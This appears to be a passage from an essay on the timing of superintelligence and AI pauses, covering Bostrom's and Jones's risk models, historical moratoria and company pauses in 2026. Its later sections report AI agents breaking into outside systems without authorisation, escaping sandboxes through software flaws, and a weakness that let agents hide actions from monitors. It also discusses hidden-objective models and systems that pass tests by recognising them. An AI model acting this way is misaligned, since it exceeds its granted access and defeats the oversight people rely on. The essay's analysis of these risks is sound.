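His simplest test compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without superintelligence, he says, the average person has about 40 years left, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year. If that chance stayed constant, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

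Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, it would be about 67 per cent.

The test leaves out the possibility of launching later, when the risk might be lower, so a limit of 97 per cent doesn't mean that people should accept a risk that high.

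### How long is it worth waiting?

To find the best time to launch, Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same mortality hazard, meaning chance of dying per year. It is *m*<sub>0</sub> before launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> after a successful one. Let *P* be the risk of catastrophe at launch, and suppose that safety work reduces it at a rate *k*, so that it falls by *kP* a year. Waiting another year then has three effects:

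- A fraction *m*<sub>0</sub> of people die. Each loses a 1 − *P* chance of living another 1/*m*<sub>1</sub> years.
- The risk falls by *kP*, which gives each survivor that much more chance of living another 1/*m*<sub>1</sub> years.
- People get a year of ordinary life before they face the risk.

It is time to launch when the loss equals the gains:

*m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *P*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> = *kP*/*m*<sub>1</sub> + 1

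Multiplying by *m*<sub>1</sub> and rearranging gives the risk at which to launch:

*P* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*)

Bostrom sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> at 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, *k* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The threshold is then 0.0243/0.130, or about 19 per cent. The risk takes about nine years to fall that far if it starts at 50 per cent, and about eight months if it starts at 20 per cent. If it starts at 5 per cent, there is no reason to wait. The formula in Bostrom's appendix gives the same waits. They also fit his finding that the best delay is usually under ten years across many combinations of starting risk and safety progress.

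The best delay is shorter when safety work is either very fast or very slow:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

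Waiting isn't worth it if safety work is too slow to make the launch much safer, because people die in the meantime. If the work is fast, the launch soon becomes safe enough and the wait is short. The best delays are longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but real. For example, if the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best delay is about 31 years. So even someone who cares only about people alive now can support a long delay if she is pessimistic enough.

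These waits also depend heavily on how many people die each year. With *m*<sub>0</sub> at 1/40, about 200 million people, or 2.5 per cent, would die in the first year. The true figure is about 62 million, or 0.75 per cent, because most people are still far from old age. Bostrom's hazard gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years, which are the years that matter for a short delay.

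People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so 1 per cent a year is a more realistic figure for the next couple of decades. At that death rate, and with risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the threshold drops from 19 per cent to 8 per cent. The best wait is then about 17 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, and nearly nine years if it starts at 20 per cent. The argument still supports launching eventually, but only after a delay about as long as that in Plan A, which postpones superintelligence until 2040.

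Bostrom also adds some complications. The waits below are based on an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, and on his original mortality figures.

| What the calculation includes | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years |
| And future years count for 3% less with each year of distance | 11.3 years |
| And life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
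| And each extra year of life adds less value than the one before | about 8.5 years |

Discounting the future favours a later launch, because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. But if life after launch would be much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch. The last row represents risk aversion. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, and people who are this averse to risk will wait longer for better odds.

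All of this assumes that someone knows how fast safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom also tries models in which that rate changes once the finished system exists, or in which tests reveal how dangerous the system is, but he has to assume those figures too.

### How much risk is wealth worth?

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, published in an economics journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction that would justify. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent for each year it runs but carries a 1 per cent annual chance of killing everyone.

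He notes that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the extra growth exceeds the risk multiplied by this ratio. At a ratio of six, the gain is 10 per cent of a year's consumption and the expected loss is 1 per cent × 6, or 6 per cent. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. They should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches ten.

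How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 33 per cent chance of extinction. When γ is 2, extra consumption loses value much faster, so they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent risk. If the AI's annual extinction risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they shouldn't switch it on for either value of γ.

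This is because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is 2. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, a year's wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c* in Jones's units. It is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never more than 7, so no amount of wealth could make a year of life more than a sixth better than it is now.

In a second model, Jones treats the risk as a single gamble and lets AI lengthen lives as well. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth accepting.

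| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters much more than becoming infinitely rich. Extinction and better medicine both change how many years people live, so the two trade off directly. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year on top of the 1 per cent death rate, for a total of 2 per cent. Halving the death rate reduces that to 1.5 per cent and makes the future worth a third more. For that gain alone, people could accept an extinction risk of up to 25 per cent.

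Jones also finds that if people discount the future less, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent when AI halves mortality. In *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, caring more about the distant future was a reason for more caution. The conclusions seem to differ because Jones considers only two options, using AI or never using it, and never using it means shorter lives for every later generation. If people could get the same longer lives a century later by a safer route, they would lose only a century of the benefit by waiting.

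Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay until the risk can't go any lower. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) adds that possibility by considering a six-month pause that reduces AI's annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause makes things slightly worse in most cases because it postpones growth, but in the best case it raises the value of the future by 3.27 per cent. Houlden has since reported a coding error that hid some cases in which a longer pause is best.

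### Would superintelligence deliver the extra years?

Critics of Bostrom's paper doubt that everyone would get 1,400 years, because researchers would have to turn a superintelligence's ideas into treatments, test them and get them to billions of people, and someone would have to pay. Bostrom himself doesn't expect AI just short of superintelligence to cut death rates quickly, because new medicines need long trials. Yet in his model the death rate falls as soon as a superintelligence is launched successfully.

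However, the limit stays high even if a successful launch is unlikely to give people 1,400 years. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that it does, and they otherwise get the usual 40, their life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the limit would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance, it would be 25 per cent. The limits are this high because even a small chance of a very long life adds many expected years, so anyone who doubts that a 1,400-year life is worth 35 times as much as a 40-year one should give them much less weight.

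Bostrom also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Some critics point out that a superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, might keep others in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. That would lower the risk worth accepting. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people might be able to accept a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

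A further objection is that medicine may improve without superintelligence. Suppose better treatments raised average remaining life to 200 years. With risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the risk threshold for launch would drop from 19 per cent to about 4 per cent. The best wait would be about 24 years from a starting risk of 50 per cent, and about 16 years from 20 per cent. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay, even before it arrives, if people can see it coming. But he doesn't estimate how likely one is in the next few decades, and his critics think the case for haste depends on that likelihood.

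The number of lives lost to a delay also depends on which AI it holds back. Plan A still allows AI as good as the best human experts, which could do a lot of medical research. The only lives lost to its delay would be those that a superintelligence could save and expert-level AI couldn't. A halt at today's AI tools, as in MIRI's treaty, would lead to more deaths.

### Later generations and consent

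Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his views about AI, objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future people. The paper says that it covers only existing people, but Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is still responsible for what he chooses to study first. Häggström fears that policymakers will treat the paper's conclusions as advice, and that Bostrom could then say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

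Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He has also told critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. These caveats are a reasonable defence of the research, but they also mean that readers can't take the delays he calculates as his overall recommendation.

Even a modest concern for later generations lengthens those delays considerably. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make the future safer. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they would wait about 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 per cent. People who cared only about themselves would wait eight months and face a risk of about 19 per cent.

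It is less clear whether people care that much. Bostrom is surely right that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live centuries from now. But governments also plan hundreds of years ahead when they make rules for storing nuclear waste, and someone who would pay little to help distant descendants may still care a lot whether any exist.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. He doubts that most of them would accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to surgery, but a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds, and a launch would affect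 all eight billion people, including those who refuse.

Someone who favours a launch could reply that not everyone consents to a delay either. A woman with a fatal illness might gladly take the risk, and the majority would be refusing it on her behalf. But most people think it is worse to kill someone who has refused a risk than to fail to save someone who would have taken it. On that view, it is mainly up to those who want to launch to get consent.

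A related objection is that Bostrom's test depends only on the average. He lets *x* stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of people who die. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the launch would pass the test, though hardly anyone would approve of it.

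### Old and young, rich and poor

A single mortality hazard for everyone also hides a conflict between the old and the young. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will give everyone. If she cares only about how long she lives, a launch now offers her nothing that she couldn't get more safely later. She would do best to wait for decades, until age had raised her own chance of dying. But if safety work cuts the risk of a launch by 10 per cent a year, an 80-year-old with a 6 per cent chance of dying each year should want a launch as soon as that risk falls to about 36 per cent.

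Older people often care about their grandchildren, which might make them more patient. But Bostrom points out that younger people also care about their parents and grandparents, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

He thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, and those close to death can't wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but he finds that their people have somewhat fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

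The answer changes if a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little. The young would then have much more at stake than the old, and the best delay would be much longer. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old age now brings illness and loneliness that superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health during the rest of it. So even people in poor health usually value the time they have left, which is some evidence against the view that years after 70 add little.

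Jones's model also implies that rich and poor people should make different choices about AI. When γ is 2, the average American values a year of life at six times her annual consumption, while someone who consumes half as much values it at two and a half times his. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 2 per cent annual risk, the average American should refuse it and the poorer person should accept it. But Jones assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the owners of the AI keep most of the gains, a poor person could face the same danger as everyone else for very little in return.

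### Rivals, other dangers and enforcement

These models assume that one decision-maker chooses the launch date, but real companies and governments have rivals. Suppose a careful developer's system would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if launched today, and each year of waiting would cut that risk by a tenth. A careless rival will launch in two years with a 40 per cent risk. If the careful developer waits two years, it can cut the risk to about 16 per cent. If it waits three, the rival launches first, with the 40 per cent risk. Delay by one developer therefore helps only while its lead lasts, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months.

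Bostrom still finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself. When a single government imposes a pause, research may move to less careful countries, or into military programmes if the ban exempts national security. An international agreement could prevent some of that, but governments might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance abruptly when it ended. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so his list shows how a pause could do harm but not how likely that is.

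Waiting also prolongs humanity's exposure to dangers that a superintelligence might help to remove, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who takes the impersonal view can adapt the earlier rule by replacing the mortality hazard with the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, and setting that chance at zero after a successful launch. Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* for these other risks add up to roughly 0.1 per cent a year. If safety work reduces the risk from AI by 10 per cent a year, she should launch when the AI risk falls below about 1 per cent. That would take about 38 years from a starting risk of 50 per cent, and 29 years from 20 per cent. If the other dangers came to 1 per cent a year, the threshold would be about 9 per cent, and the waits from the same starting risks would be about 17 and 8 years.

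A long delay would also be hard to enforce without giving governments more power. At first, inspectors could concentrate on a few very large data centres. But suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a dangerous system every year. A project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 100 in ten years, which might fit in an ordinary office. Governments would then have to monitor many more buildings, or restrict what researchers may study and publish.

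Bostrom worries that such powers could eventually lead to a global totalitarian system. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove would itself be an existential catastrophe, so anyone who takes the impersonal view must give this risk serious weight. If enforcing a delay carried a 1 per cent chance of such a tyranny, that would cancel out a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk from AI.

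## Would waiting yield the missing knowledge, and would the wait end?

Putting off an irreversible step keeps the choice open, but this helps only if the delay might reveal something that would change the decision. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why an open choice has value. Arrow and Fisher considered a planner deciding whether to develop a natural area. She can't restore the area once she has developed it, but if she leaves it alone this year, she can still develop it next year, when she may know more about what each use is worth. If she compares only the average benefits of developing and preserving, she will develop too readily, because she ignores the value of what she might learn by waiting.

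Suppose a superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of being good, worth 100, and a 20 per cent chance of being ruinous, worth −1,000. Launching it at once is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120, so never launching, worth 0, is better. Now suppose the developers can wait, at a cost of 5, while researchers build a test. The test gives the right answer with probability *a*, whether the system is good or ruinous. If the developers launch only when the system passes, waiting is worth

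0.8 × *a* × 100 − 0.2 × (1 − *a*) × 1,000 − 5 = 280*a* − 205

Waiting is worth 47 with a 90 per cent accurate test, but −9 with a 70 per cent accurate one, which makes never launching the better choice in the second case. The break-even accuracy is 205/280, or about 73 per cent.

If the test were 70 per cent accurate, a system that passed would still have a 9.7 per cent chance of being ruinous, and a launch makes sense only if that chance is below about 9.1 per cent. The developers should therefore refuse to launch whatever the result, so the test they paid for couldn't change their decision. A second test of the same accuracy could make waiting worthwhile. If the developers paid for both and launched only after two passes, waiting would be worth about 11, provided the tests' errors were independent. If a system could pass both tests with the same trick, the second would add to the cost without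 adding any information.

Waiting can be better even when launching now looks good. If the chance of ruin is 5 per cent instead of 20, launching now is worth 45, but waiting for the 90 per cent test is worth about 76.

In practice, nobody knows how accurate a safety test is until they have tried it on systems with known faults. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internal workings or training data. Such experiments show roughly how accurate a test is, but only for faults that someone thought to plant, in models much weaker than a superintelligence.

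### Can people learn about harms without using the technology?

Economists who model how fast society should adopt a risky technology reach different conclusions depending on where they assume information about the risk comes from. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy where each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. Industries that have switched can't always switch back. Society grows more confident in the technology as time passes without a disaster. Suppose the technology has a 50 per cent chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the danger has a 20 per cent chance of coming to light each year. If no danger has come to light after five years, the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen to about 25 per cent.

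Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should usually adopt such a technology slowly at first and then speed up. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied in 2024 that this result depends on how regulators learn. If they discover harms only when people use AI in the real world, society should generally adopt it faster, so that the harms show up sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can withdraw the AI afterwards.

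Suppose the AI office system has a fault that ruins the accounts of one firm in a thousand each year. If 100 firms use the system, the chance that anyone will come across the fault in a year is about 10 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent if 3,000 firms use it. A regulator who limited the system to 100 firms would have to wait about 30 years for the same 95 per cent chance.

She might not need any real firms, though. The developer could run thousands of copies of the system on invented accounts in an afternoon. People can often find faults, dangerous abilities and weaknesses in containment this way. Gans's argument is stronger for effects that depend on how people react, because laboratory tests can't show whether dismissed clerks will find other work or how they will vote. It doesn't apply to a fault that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

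Pausing the development of stronger AI also doesn't have to stop people from using the AI they have. Economists could keep studying how today's tools affect hiring and pay, and the pause would let their measurements catch up with the technology. Their findings would be about weaker AI, but might still help them predict the effects of stronger AI, as in Croy's example of the electric car.

### Studying the real system

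Nick Bostrom uses a life-expectancy model to find the best launch date. He first assumes that safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate, then considers a more complicated version in which researchers learn much faster once the finished system exists.

| Period | Length | Safety progress | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | Until someone builds it | Moderate | Researchers can study only weaker systems |
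| Just after it exists | Weeks to months | Very fast | They can examine the real system and increase its abilities slowly |
| The following year or so | About a year | Fast | They have solved the easiest problems, but advanced AI helps them |
| The next several years | Several years | Moderate again | The remaining problems are harder |
| After that | Indefinite | Very slow | Only basic research or new kinds of design would help |

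An invented example illustrates how this affects the best time to launch. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent when the system first exists. Three months of intensive study halve it to 10 per cent, and another year halves it to 5 per cent. After that, it falls each year by a twentieth of its remaining value. Waiting another year after the first 15 months would therefore reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, while nearly 1 per cent of the people alive would die of other causes. Someone who cares only about the life expectancy of people alive today should launch at 15 months. If the risk had fallen at the slow rate from the start, it would have taken about 27 years to reach 5 per cent.

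Bostrom describes the best strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers would build the system quickly and then pause before using it widely, often for months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, they should even build it sooner than they otherwise would, so that researchers can start studying it.

However, he assumes the burst of progress, which nobody has measured. The assumption is reasonable, since researchers could test the actual system and use it in their work. But if the system hid its aims, they might fix all the faults they could see and wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even with AI helping the safety researchers.

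If the invented example had no burst, and the risk fell by a twentieth each year from the start, the best wait would be more than five years. People would then launch at a risk of about 15 per cent, so they would wait longer than with the burst and still face three times the risk.

The world might also become more dangerous once such a system was close. Bostrom mentions new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones and a war over who controls the technology. He finds that if death rates doubled at that point, the best pause would be somewhat shorter.

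### A rule for responding to evidence

The phased model still assumes that people know how risky the system is. Bostrom relaxes this assumption by supposing that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, for an average of 50 per cent. Researchers test the system again each time their work has cut the underlying risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 20 per cent risk passes four times out of five.

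Passing one test would lower the average estimate from 50 to about 20 per cent, even if researchers had made no improvements. Passing a second would lower it to about 12 per cent, and passing a third to about 9. Failing the first test would raise it to about 80 per cent. The tests are therefore good at exposing very dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, because systems at either level usually pass.

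When people expect safety tests to provide more evidence about a system, they do better to decide how they will respond to the results than to fix a launch date. They can then launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy of this kind still leads to a fairly short average delay, though the delay is longer if the system starts out very dangerous. A government that fixed the end of a pause at 2040 would wait too long if the system had clearly become safe before then, and would end the pause too soon if the system was still failing tests in 2039.

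The policy works only if decision-makers are willing to act on a bad result and a system's chance of failing a test reflects how dangerous it is. A dangerous system that could recognise tests and behave well in them would pass every time.

### How much could people learn during a pause?

Robin Hanson expects researchers to learn little during a pause, since most of what people know about AI comes from using it. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest model available. She thought developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well, so a pause that limited researchers to models no stronger than that would prevent them from testing their ideas on models that are harder to align.

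Belrose also pointed to the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and worked mostly on theory. She judged that this work did very little to show how to align powerful systems, and that some of it misled people. That history is good evidence that theory without experiments can go wrong, but researchers would have far more to study during a pause now than they had then. They could examine models that write software, use the internet and have broken into other companies' computers.

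Both sides can cite the break-ins of 2026. If development had stopped at GPT-4, the break-ins would not have happened, but researchers would not have seen how stronger models misbehave when they have access to real networks. Now that researchers have seen this, they could study its causes and test their remedies for years without building a stronger model, but they couldn't be sure the same remedies would work on a superintelligence.

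Some useful work doesn't require stronger AI. Engineers could develop the devices that Plan A needs to check whether a data centre is training a model, and governments could practise inspecting each other's data centres. Mathematicians could look for designs that are easier to prove things about. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have suggested creating genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through the transition. That would take decades, because the children would first have to grow up.

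The researcher Katja Grace has argued for pausing as soon as possible. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds that people who wait for a more useful moment to pause may no longer be able to. Once AI can do most jobs, the companies that sell it will have far more money at stake and will lobby harder against a pause. AI that speeds up safety research will also speed up work on stronger AI, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person in a garage can do research that used to take a team of PhDs, inspectors will have much more trouble detecting it.

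Dickens also doubts that developers who have kept their lead until the last minute will judge the danger fairly, because stopping would certainly cost them money and continuing would only possibly lead to disaster. He says one important reason a later pause might be easier is that the public already dislikes AI and will probably dislike it much more if it takes people's jobs.

This is a serious problem for the plan to build the system quickly and then hold it back, because that plan relies on people stopping when Dickens thinks stopping will be hardest. Bostrom thinks stopping may be easier then, because competition and technical difficulty largely determine when someone builds the system, while a few company leaders or officials may be able to decide how long to hold it back. He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again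 when it would help more.

### Has anyone waited for evidence and then said yes?

Even if people learned enough during a pause, someone would have to let development resume. Hanson doubts that this would happen. He opposes a pause, partly because of how badly past attempts to block change have gone. He says that authorities have blocked big changes and outside forces have later unblocked them, but that no committee has waited until a change seemed good and then allowed it. Bostrom lists a related risk of pausing, which is that a brief moratorium might become a permanent ban.

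Research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genes from different organisms, is probably the best counterexample. In a letter published in July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including some that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in June 1976, less than two years after the letter.

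The scientists at Asilomar had to agree on how to keep bacteria inside a laboratory, which they could do without predicting what genetic engineering would do to farming, medicine or society. They could make escape less likely by using sealed rooms and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside, and the biologist Roy Curtiss developed such a strain while the restrictions were in force.

Some of the most reassuring evidence came after the research had resumed. In experiments reported in 1979, scientists in a high-security laboratory put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules over the following years. The moratorium gave people time to agree on precautions, and they then learned about the danger by doing the experiments under those precautions.

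A local dispute fits Hanson's description of a committee even more closely. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to review the research. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing it with extra safeguards, and the council agreed the next month.

Hanson could reply that these were small groups making decisions about laboratory work, and that few people had money at stake. Drug regulators make far more such decisions, with a lot of money at stake. Since 1962, American companies have had to show that a new drug works, not just that it is safe, before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration approved 50 new drugs in 2024, so a regulator can wait for evidence and still routinely approve products.

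A company seeking approval for a drug knows roughly what it has to show, and can show it by testing the drug on a few volunteers and then on hundreds or thousands more. The regulator learns from the drug's use without exposing everyone to it. Developers could test the AI office system similarly. But even a small trial of a superintelligence that might escape human control could put everyone at risk. A drug is also not usually the sort of big change Hanson means.

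Nuclear power is a big change, and its history gives him more support. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American regulators stopped licensing new reactors to operate. They resumed in 1980 after adding safety requirements, but issued no construction permit for a new reactor until 2012. Cost explains much of that gap, since electricity companies had begun cancelling orders before the accident.

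In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. The United States still has no permanent disposal site for that waste. Electricity companies couldn't meet the condition, because only the federal government could approve a method. Wisconsin repealed a similar law in 2016 and Kentucky did in 2017, although no site had opened. These repeals fit the pattern Hanson describes, in which legislators give up on a condition that nobody has met.

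His claim that no committee has ever waited for a change to seem good and then allowed it is therefore too strong, but a wait can last for decades. The DNA researchers badly wanted to get back to their experiments, and they could work on the precautions that would end their moratorium. California's electricity companies also wanted their ban to end but couldn't make that happen. A pause on superintelligence that lasted until scientists broadly agreed it was safe would fall between these two cases, because researchers could work towards agreement but nobody could guarantee it.

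### The pauses of 2026

AI companies' own pauses have so far ended much sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work twice between July and November 2026, not counting delays to particular releases.

| Pause | What stopped | What the company wanted before resuming | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training of its most advanced models | Better isolation, monitoring and alignment training | Two weeks, but longer for the largest runs |
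| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training | Real-time monitoring and stronger isolation | Several weeks for most of the training |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Repairs to the ways out that its own testers found | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next model | Better protection against theft, and better alignment | At least six weeks, to January |

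OpenAI's summer pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Forlini (2026) reported the pause on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. According to OpenAI, it then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for doing well, until it had set higher standards for them. It restarted a large run on 28 August. OpenAI also kept many other projects on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

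Anthropic paused after its models got into real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in three incidents, a misconfigured test gave the models internet access. In another, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was given internet access on purpose but took actions that nobody had authorised. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading companies to reveal such a pause.

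Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria. The news site OODA Loop reported that most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by early September, while some of the riskier training tasks were waiting for human review or better monitoring tools.

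Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can complete only by breaking the rules. These tests should help to catch the same fault again, but Anthropic says it still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

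OpenAI paused model training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October.

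So OpenAI learned something useful in 11 days, which counts against the view that people learn little during a pause. But it did so by running its strongest models as attackers. Researchers limited to older models might have missed some of the flaws, which gives some support to both Hanson and Bostrom.

The repairs may not have been enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

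On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. The company has used the time to move researchers to safety work and, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), to fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continues and, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), will recover some of the lost time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier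 models.

These pauses were for better security, monitoring and alignment, and none required anyone to predict AI's effects on jobs or politics. The companies' own staff could work on those improvements, which partly explains why the finished pauses were so short. Each company decided for itself when it had done enough. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training really starts. Hanson fears that regulators may delay a new technology too long because they get no benefit from it. Companies have a reason to end a pause too soon, since they lose money every week they wait.

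Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

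Anthropic has also introduced a wait that doesn't depend on evidence. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Such a wait is sure to end, because nobody has to show anything first. For the same reason, Anthropic could start using a dangerous model to develop its successor on the fifteenth day unless another rule prevented it.

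## What can be prepared without knowing the outcome?

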